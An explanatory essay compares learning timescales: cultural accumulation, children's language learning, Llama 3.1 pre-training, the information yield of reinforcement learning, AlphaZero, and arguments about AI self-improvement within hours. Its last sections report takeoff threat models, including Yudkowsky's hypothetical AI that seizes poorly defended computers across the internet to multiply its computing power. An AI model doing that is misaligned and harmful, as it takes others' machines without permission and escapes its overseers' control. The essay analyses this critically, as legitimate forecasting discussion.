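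Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that people inherit, improve and pass on, until the result is more than any one person could have invented. It develops on its own timescale, which a comparison of evolution, human learning, network training and AI self-improvement leaves out. People change a shared stock of knowledge, tools and institutions, and select among the changes by copying what seems to work. One cycle can be as short as an afternoon in which one person shows another how to tie a knot. The whole process has taken at least 2.6 million years counting from stone tools, about 5,000 from writing and about 400 from modern experimental science. Some writers separately credit culture with the rise of humans over other apes.

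The twenty years of an education therefore measure how long it takes to pass on knowledge rather than discover it. In a rare case in Nicaragua, children had to do some of the discovering. In the late 1970s, deaf children who had mostly grown up apart from one another came together in new schools in Managua. They had no common sign language, and their teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish. The first pupils combined the gestures they had used at home into a shared system. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned that system and made its grammar more regular, and it is now a full language. A deaf child whose parents sign learns an existing language in her first few years, about as fast as a hearing child learns to speak. The Nicaraguan children needed a community, more than one intake of pupils and a decade or two to develop a language nobody had taught them, but their success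 shows that children can create language as well as copy it.

Passing on knowledge has also taken longer as the amount of it has grown. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) found that the age at which American inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade in the late twentieth century. He attributed this to the growing amount they had to learn before they could add anything new.

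### Twenty years in bits

How much information passes through a person in those twenty years depends heavily on where one measures it. The lowest rates come from behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of typing, movement, perception and memory, and found rates of around 10 bits per second for all of them. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess it from the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

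*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that such a rate counts pressing a different key, which changes the text, but not pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain works at far more than 10 bits per second if one includes unconscious control of the body, such as the constant adjustments that keep a walker upright. The 10-bit figure is best taken as the rate at which a person makes choices that matter to a task.

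Small children sleep for about half the day and teenagers for about a third, so 14 waking hours is a reasonable average for the whole period. Twenty years then contain

20 × 365 × 14 × 3,600 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁸ waking seconds.

Over twenty years of waking time, 10 bits per second gives 3.7 billion bits, or about 460 megabytes. This total is generous because the rate comes from adults doing tasks they have practised, such as typing, which a baby can't do. Zheng and Meister put the input to the senses at about a billion bits per second, most of it from the eyes. Over the same period, that gives 3.7 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 46 million gigabytes, a hundred million times as much. Much of that input is redundant. A wall, for example, looks almost the same from one moment to the next.

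Neither total measures how much the girl has learned, because she may learn nothing from brushing her teeth for the thousandth time, yet remember a stranger's face for years after watching them for a minute. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates that adults retain about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes one of Landauer's methods. Landauer took experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, and divided the information retained by the time spent studying. The result was about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, the girl would have retained about 740 million bits from her waking time by the age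 of twenty, assuming people forget nothing more after the tests.

These numbers depend on what the tests demanded. Someone who only has to say whether she has seen a picture before needs very little information about it. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item. Ten bits are enough to rule out all but about one in a thousand other pictures, but the person may remember far more than the test revealed. Merkle adds that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and that the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. In a 1988 exchange with a critic, Landauer defended it as an estimate of how much people remember, not of their underlying capacities. Estimates from anatomy are far higher. If each of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses stored a few bits,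 the brain could hold at least ten thousand times as much as Landauer estimated, but nobody knows how many synapses store separate memories.

For language alone, Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the information an English speaker has acquired by eighteen. They subtracted the uncertainty a person has left after learning from the uncertainty she had before it:

information learned = H(before) − H(after)

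Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings account for nearly all of this, 12 million bits. They assumed that a person knows 40,000 words and idioms, that each meaning is a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, and that learning each meaning yields about one bit per dimension. The sounds of words add 400,000 bits and their frequencies 80,000. Syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, adds about 700.

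The estimate for word meanings is the weakest part, and it largely determines the total. There is no agreed theory of what a meaning is. For their lower bound, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words, which would take about 554,000 bits. If each meaning instead has 500 dimensions, and each dimension takes two bits, learning the meanings takes 40 million bits. The full estimate therefore ranges from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Even the best guess is only 1,900 bits a day, or one bit for every 27 seconds awake. A learner takes in a billion bits a second, so either she is very selective or her brain stores a great deal that these methods don't measure.

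### How few words a child needs

Language also allows the most direct comparison between children and neural networks, because both learn from words, which researchers can count. The comparison is about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. This is separate from speed in years, since a computer can process in a day as many words as a child hears in her whole childhood.

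Recordings from small devices that children wear all day suggest that they hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or up to 84 million by age twelve. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age thirteen, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an older estimate of 350 million by college age. The totals vary with the family and with which words are counted, since a word from a television in the next room probably teaches a child less than one from a parent pointing at a dog. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, typically train on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is 10,000 to 100,000 times the 100 million words estimated for a thirteen-year-old.

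The ratio overstates how much data grammar requires, because companies train models on trillions of words to teach them many other things as well. BLiMP, a common grammar test, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that two small models scored 0.74 and 0.81 after training on about 230 billion words, which is still more than 2,000 times a child's hundred million.

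Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition, has tested how well models can learn from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results. The best model on BLiMP, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million. The two small models learned only to predict the next word, but GPT-BERT also learned to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. So a better method can replace a great deal of data, at least on this test. Individual adults score about 0.89, and the majority vote of a group of adults scores 0.96. Bazin and colleagues argue that adults are a fair standard because several studies indicate that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

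On harder material the models fall well behind. A model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of constructions that children master despite rarely hearing them, a subject of long debate among linguists. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a far larger model on BLiMP, a grammar test, but that scores on a test of everyday world knowledge were close to chance. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years, found the same division. Extra transcripts improved grammar at an acceptable rate, but they improved knowledge of meaning and of the world more slowly than extra artificial training text did.

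The competition gives models some advantages over a child. Entrants may train their models on the 100 million words about ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Much of the text is also written language, which is tidier than speech. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of language, but not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind.

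A child, on the other hand, has advantages that no transcript contains. She sees what people are talking about, and they answer her. So far, attempts to give models similar help have had disappointing results. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for the 2026 competition, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry trained with images had beaten the organisers' baselines, and that no entry trained on feedback from a larger model had beaten the best text-only entries. Few teams tried images, and the way the competition supplied them may have held the models back. Ordering the training data from easy to hard has not reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues also found that models did equally well on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia or of conversations with children. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn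 in different ways.

The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found a more specific difference. He used checklists on which parents had repeatedly marked the words their children said, covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

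tᵏ

where t is her age and k measures acceleration. If every hour of speech were worth the same, k would be 1, and the odds would double when her age doubled. The data gave values between 10.6 and 13.3. With a k of 11, the odds rise about 2,000-fold between a child's first and second birthdays. A toddler may hear a common word thousands of times before she says it, while a few years later she can pick up the name of an unfamiliar animal in one visit to a zoo.

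Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found values of k around 1. Each further batch of data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error. The children's acceleration may come from a maturing brain with better memory and faster processing, or from using the words they already know to work out new ones. His evidence can't separate these causes, because it consists of curves fitted to parents' reports, which also reflect how readily a child talks. Large language models acquire something like the second ability, since they can pick up a new word from a few examples in the text they are given. But according to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite, the internal machinery for learning from context appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many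 times more language than the girl will have heard by twenty.

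## A neural network trained in weeks or months

Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it for about three months. The model processed 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age thirteen. It learned from them by repeating one short procedure about a million times.

### One update, step by step

The procedure begins with a piece of text, such as "The sky is blue". Given the first three words, the model multiplies and adds its way through layers of parameters and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "blue" a probability of 1/8. The error, called the loss, is

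loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Here the loss is 3 bits. It would have been 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, and zero if the model had been certain of "blue". Nobody has to label the text, because the text contains its own answers.

An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss through the layers. For every parameter, it calculates how much the loss would rise if that parameter were slightly larger. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little against its slope:

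new value = old value − η × slope

The number η is the learning rate. If it is 0.01, a parameter of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. The method Meta used also smooths each slope over recent updates and rescales the steps, but it moves the parameters for the same reason.

A change that makes "blue" more likely in this sentence may worsen the predictions for a weather report. The program therefore averages the slopes over a large batch of text, makes one update, and moves on to the next batch.

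### Llama 3.1 405B in numbers

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents this run unusually fully. The model has 405 billion parameters. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition during prediction, and about four more operations during backpropagation. The total is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, around 41 percent of its theoretical maximum. At that speed the whole computation would take 67 days, but the research group Epoch AI lists the run at 89 days. Part of the difference is because Meta used only half of these chips in one stage and the run stopped repeatedly.

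In one 54-day period, the training run stopped 466 times, about once every three hours. Only 47 of the stops were planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the rest. The failure of one chip could halt all the others because every chip has to finish its share of a batch before the next update. Automatic restarts kept the time spent on useful training above 90 percent, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

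The batch size started at 4 million tokens, doubled to 8 million almost at once, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. Dividing the training text by these batch sizes gives about 1.15 million updates (close to the 1.2 million in Meta's schedule), or one every seven seconds. The steps also became smaller, because after a short warm-up the schedule gradually lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak.

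The number of updates depends partly on batch size. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, described its model Kimi K2 in a 2025 technical report. Kimi K2 processed 15.5 trillion tokens, almost exactly as many as Llama, but in batches of 67 million, so it needed only about 230,000 updates. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so by the same formula its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of Llama's.

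### Gains that shrink during a run

The loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. For a model of fixed size, researchers describe the fall with a power law:

L(D) = E + B/Dᵇ

D is the number of tokens processed, and L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that would remain however much text the model saw, partly because some text is unpredictable, such as a stranger's phone number after the words "call me on". B and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated b at about 0.28 in 2022.

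If we round b to 0.3, each tenfold increase in text halves the part of the loss that training can still remove. Suppose this part is 1.6 bits after a billion tokens. It then falls to 0.8 bits after 10 billion, 0.4 after 100 billion, 0.2 after a trillion and 0.1 after 10 trillion. Llama processed about 175 billion tokens a day on average. At that pace, the fall from 1.6 to 0.8 bits takes about an hour and a quarter, while the fall from 0.2 to 0.1 takes more than seven weeks. The average rate of improvement, in bits per day, is 8,000 times higher in the earlier period, so a single rate for the whole run would be wrong for almost all of it.

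This example simplifies what happens inside a run, because researchers fit such curves mostly to finished runs of different lengths. Changing the learning rate can bend the curve. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that when developers suddenly lower the learning rate after holding it constant for a long time, the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of updates and then levels off again. The essay attributes the drop to small steps reaching fine improvements that large steps keep jumping over.

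Loss is also different from capability. Before the main run, Meta trained many small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Meta estimated from the fitted curves that the full budget, 3,800 times the largest trial budget, would be best used to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. It also used the trials to predict the final model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily with the logarithm of computation, but the share of questions answered correctly followed an S-shaped curve as that loss fell. Scores on such a test can therefore stay near the level of guessing for a long time, rise quickly and then flatten while the loss falls smoothly.

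### Why runs became longer, and when they are too long

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. A longer run lets a developer use more computation without buying more chips or securing a larger power supply. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

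| Model | Published | Days | FLOP | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²² |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² |

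The training times and FLOP figures come from Epoch AI, which has to estimate many of them because some developers publish little. In these examples, training times grew mostly before 2023. GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Grok 3 each took about three months to train, although Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. EXAONE 4.0, an open-weight model from the South Korean company LG, took 1.5 times as long as Llama but used a fourteenth of the computation.

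Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why a run can be too long to be worth starting. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting now leaves the most time for training, but waiting gives access to better chips. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T obtains an amount proportional to

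e^(gS) × (T − S).

If chips improve by a fraction g per year, and a training run starts at time S and ends at a fixed time T, both in years, then starting one day later improves the chips by a fraction g/365 but uses up a fraction 1/(365 × (T − S)) of the remaining time. The gain and loss balance when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g years. A longer run would be overtaken by one that started later on better chips.

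In Epoch's newer estimates, computation per dollar multiplies by 1.35 each year, so g is ln 1.35, or 0.30. This alone gives a limit of more than three years. Better algorithms matter more. If they make computation three times as effective each year, they add ln 3, or 1.10, to g, and the limit falls to 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. A two-year run started today would use the equivalent of two years of today's computation. A developer with the same budget who waited fifteen months and then trained for about nine would use the equivalent of more than four years.

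Epoch's confidence interval for this limit is 6 to 14 months. If past trends continue, the largest runs would reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers could increase computation only by using more or better chips. Under the same formula, faster progress in algorithms would lower the limit, to under five months if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

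The limit on a run's length depends on what the developer can change during the run. Sevilla and colleagues found that growing budgets shorten the best run to about 6.5 months if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. If new money can buy extra chips during the run, there is less reason to delay starting, and the best length rises to 10.2 months. They assumed that the training method stays fixed, which is only partly true. Meta, for example, changed its mix of training text during the Llama run, adding more mathematics and non-English text, as well as more recent web pages. Uncertainty favors shorter runs, because a developer who may learn something useful next month has a reason not to commit its chips for a year.

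### One reward at the end of a long task

Training on text prediction, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any document. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and complete tasks. Meta used fairly simple methods for this step with Llama, partly because it considered reinforcement learning less stable. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training.

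In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete attempt, such as a computer program and the reasoning that led to it. An automatic check then gives the attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because the reward is for the whole attempt, the update treats an important idea and an unnecessary comma in it much alike.

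If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides 1 bit of information when success and failure are equally likely. When the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. A set of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each can therefore provide at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

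In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pre-training. Once the model has learned which tokens are common and how sentences work, he estimates that each new token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, so the model gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information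 per hour of training than pre-training does.

Ord checked the 3 bits per token against GPT-4, using rough figures of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. If each parameter can store 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. Thirty bits is generous, since John Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in 2025. At that capacity, the model would have room for only about a third of a bit per token, which is still thousands of times more than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

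Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, added in 2025 that the information per attempt is also small for most of training. Suppose the right answer is a single token and an untrained model picks at random from 100,000 tokens. Seeing the answer provides 16.6 bits, while being told "right" or "wrong" provides 0.00018 bits on average. Judging by scaling laws, each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about as much computation as the one before. A model that started from scratch would therefore spend most of its training where rewards provide almost no information. Patel concluded that reinforcement learning works only after pre-training has made success reasonably common.

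Reinforcement learning works very well, although these calculations seem to predict that it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a reply to Ord and Patel, reports that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that strong gains sometimes appear after ten. Its explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern what the developer wants. Predicting every token of a web page provides far more bits, but most of them concern spelling, style or the writer's opinions.

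The essay supports this by comparing two ways of training a model on its own attempts. One is to train it to predict its successful attempts token by token, and the other is reinforcement learning. The first provides a signal at every token, so judging by bits alone, it should work much better, but the essay reports that it works less well. The essay gives no measurements, so the size of the difference is unclear. If the comparison is right, bits per token is a poor guide to how fast a model improves at a chosen task.

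The essay accepts Patel's point about the starting level. A few bits can adjust a model that already has most of the needed skill, but they can't teach a model English. For the same reason, developers now add a "mid-training" stage, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the target tasks until it succeeds at them often enough for rewards to be informative.

Ord had anticipated part of this answer. He noted that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could provide more than one bit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspected that having so few bits would make models narrow, with large gains in the skills that developers train and few surprises elsewhere. The 2026 essay also says that such training gives uneven results, but adds that pre-training doesn't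 generalise far either and only appears to because its text covers so many subjects.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that letting a reasoning model use 100 times more computation on each answer helps about as much as giving it 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A constant shortage of bits can't by itself explain why the gains shrink as reinforcement learning grows, because it would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

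### AlphaZero's nine hours

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go through reinforcement learning, without pre-training. It started with random parameters and the rules, and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours.

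| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Program overtaken | Time to overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Under 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, updating it 700,000 times on batches of 4,096 board positions. It used 5,000 specialised chips (TPUs) to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. In chess, the chips finished about 1,400 games per second. A single chip would have needed more than five years to play all the chess games, and a person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need 5,000 years. AlphaZero had played around 19 million games by the time it overtook Stockfish.

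A chess game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. All 44 million results together provide no more than about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. AlphaZero played against itself, which made the results more informative because an opponent of equal strength keeps them uncertain. It also learned from the 800 simulations it ran before each move of how the game might continue, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to bring its forecast closer to the real result and its first guess closer to the choice the simulations had reached. This computation gave AlphaZero a detailed target for every position, with no human games to copy.

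Training time depends on the set-up even when the method is nearly the same. Google DeepMind (2018) gives the same nine hours for chess and twelve for shogi for the version that appeared in *Science* a year later, but 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours. This version took 30 hours, instead of eight, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. VentureBeat reported that it used 5,000 chips to play the games but only 16 of the newer kind.

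### What the weeks leave out

AlphaZero's nine hours don't include the years DeepMind had spent on its earlier Go programs, which supplied most of AlphaZero's method. Llama's three months leave out even more, including the development of backpropagation, which became widely known in the 1980s, and of the transformer, the network design Llama uses, which Google researchers published in 2017. Before training, Meta also did trial runs, developed the software that connects thousands of chips, and filtered the text. For part of that filtering, Meta used the earlier model Llama 2 to classify web pages by whether they met its quality requirements, then trained faster programs to reproduce those classifications.

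The count of training time also leaves out failed work. Sevilla and colleagues note that errors sometimes force developers to discard half-finished runs. Engineers training an earlier Meta model, OPT, reported that hardware failures kept them from training for more than a day or two without a break. Development costs give an idea of how much effort goes into things other than chips. In an Epoch study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, hardware for 47 to 67 percent and energy for the remaining 2 to 6 percent. The hardware share includes experiments as well as the final run.

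The largest omission is the time people spent writing the text. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person writing a thousand words a day about 30 million years. Most of the words come from web pages only a few decades old, but much of the knowledge in them is centuries older. About a quarter of the tokens concerned mathematics and reasoning, and another 17 percent were computer code.

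## The claim that an AI could improve itself within hours

Developers need about three months to train a leading language model, after months of research. To improve itself within hours, an AI would have to get around both. The people who first made the claim mostly imagined a program that rewrites its own code, not a language model, and improvement within hours seemed less strange for such a program.

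### Where the hours came from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good argues that the machine could design even better machines, so that human intelligence "would be left far behind". This argument gives an order of events but no timescale, so it is consistent with an intelligence explosion that takes an afternoon or a century.

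The claim that an AI could improve itself within hours came from Yudkowsky, in a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They later published their posts as a book. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and by "local" he meant that one AI would pull ahead of everything else, including the rest of the AI field. He expected that this AI would soon be able to produce technologies that people would need decades to develop.

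His post *Hard Takeoff* explains why he expected this, using the example of interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total she has received grows by the same amount every year, y = mt. If she reinvests it, growth depends on how much she already has:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt).

An AI that gets better at improving itself can use each improvement to make further ones. Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out quickly or speed up dramatically. Progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered an unlikely coincidence.

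One reader objected that the constant m in this argument can have any value, so the same equation describes growth of 2 percent a year and growth of 2 percent a second. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions. Another reader replied that someone who can't predict how long a takeoff will last also can't rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that these are separate problems, just as an astronomer may be unable to say exactly where an asteroid will go but still know that the region of space it must cross to hit the Earth is small.

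A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he gave figures for the small target. He guessed that a self-improving AI would need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹. At two billion steps a second, a processor would finish 10¹⁵ steps in about six days and 10¹⁹ in about 160 years, so by his guess the takeoff would last less than a week or more than a century.

Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. It is naive because it treats every power of ten as about equally likely, from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe. Developers know that experiments take hours to weeks and training takes months, so these durations are much more likely than a random point on the scale. Treating them all as equally likely would be reasonable if nobody knew anything about how AI improves. By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the growth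 rate of reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long they would last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these boundaries because the length of a takeoff affects how people could respond. Governments would have time to negotiate a treaty and train specialists during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

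### A four-hour cycle at the end of two years

"Improve itself within hours" can mean that one cycle, from one finished version of the AI to the next, takes hours. It can also mean that the whole takeoff, from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, takes hours. These two durations can differ greatly, as a simple series shows.

Suppose the first cycle takes twelve months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before.

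| Cycle | Length | Total time when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 6.5 weeks | 22.5 months |
| 8 | 2.9 days | 2 years less 2.9 days |
| 12 | 4.3 hours | 2 years less 4.3 hours |

The twelfth cycle takes about four hours, so a visitor who arrived that day could truthfully report that the AI was improving itself within hours. But the process has taken nearly two years. If the first cycle takes a time T and each cycle lasts r times as long as the last, where r is less than 1, then all the cycles together take

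T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

With T at twelve months and r at 0.5, the total is 24 months. With r at 0.9, it is 120 months, or ten years. The twelfth cycle still takes almost four months, and cycles don't shorten to about four hours until the seventy-third one.

Yudkowsky had used a series of this kind in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AIs running on them take over the research. The next doubling would take two years, the one after it one year, then six months, then three. The whole series would add up to four years.

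The total also depends on the point from which it is measured. In the table, the time left after any cycle equals the length of that cycle. If the AI reaches human level at the end of the first cycle, the takeoff lasts twelve months. If it reaches human level at the end of the eighth, the takeoff lasts less than three days, although the process is the same. This may explain some of the disagreement about Yudkowsky's view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

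The formula is unrealistic because it adds up infinitely many cycles. If testing a new version takes at least a day, the cycles stop shrinking at a day and the total time keeps growing for as long as the AI keeps improving. Efficiency gains used to shorten the next cycle also can't be used to make the successor more capable. In their March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe an AI that has made training 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model.

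### Optimization power divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom offered an equation for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. The equation is close to a definition, since recalcitrance is whatever value makes it true, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence. It is useful because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how much effort is applied, and how much improvement that effort produces.

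Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like the reinvested bond. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the table. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. All three cases count as recursive self-improvement, but only in the second does intelligence grow without limit in a finite time.

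If a takeoff made an AI a thousand times as capable in five hours, its capability would have to double about ten times, or once every half hour. Algorithmic efficiency, one of the few relevant things researchers can measure, currently doubles about every seven and a half months, or 5,500 hours. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance would therefore have to be about 11,000 times as high as it is now. This is only a rough estimate of the jump, because efficiency is not the same as intelligence.

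Some of that factor could come from more effort, since a company that can run one AI researcher can run many copies around the clock. Yudkowsky also emphasized raw speed, since a nerve cell fires perhaps a hundred times a second while a processor takes billions of steps. If thinking took the same number of steps in both, a year of human thought would fit into about two seconds. Language models turned out to need far more steps. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 800 billion operations per token, so even on fast hardware such models write perhaps tens of times faster than a person talks, not millions of times.

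The rest would have to come from low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that an AI of about human level might find large gains readily available. It could read the whole internet, or move to far more hardware. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make it improve ten times as fast.

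By Yudkowsky's figures, that turns fifty years into five. He expected a larger gain, because every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, and compared the AI to a pile of uranium that starts a chain reaction when someone adds enough bricks. But developers have since used up most of these reserves of data and hardware. A language model is trained on a good part of the internet before it can write a working program, and companies already run their best models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Ten thousand times the 16,384 chips that trained Llama would be more than 160 million chips. An AI could still steal or rent some extra capacity, but the large, unused supply in Yudkowsky's example no longer looks typical.

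### Five hours on the same machines

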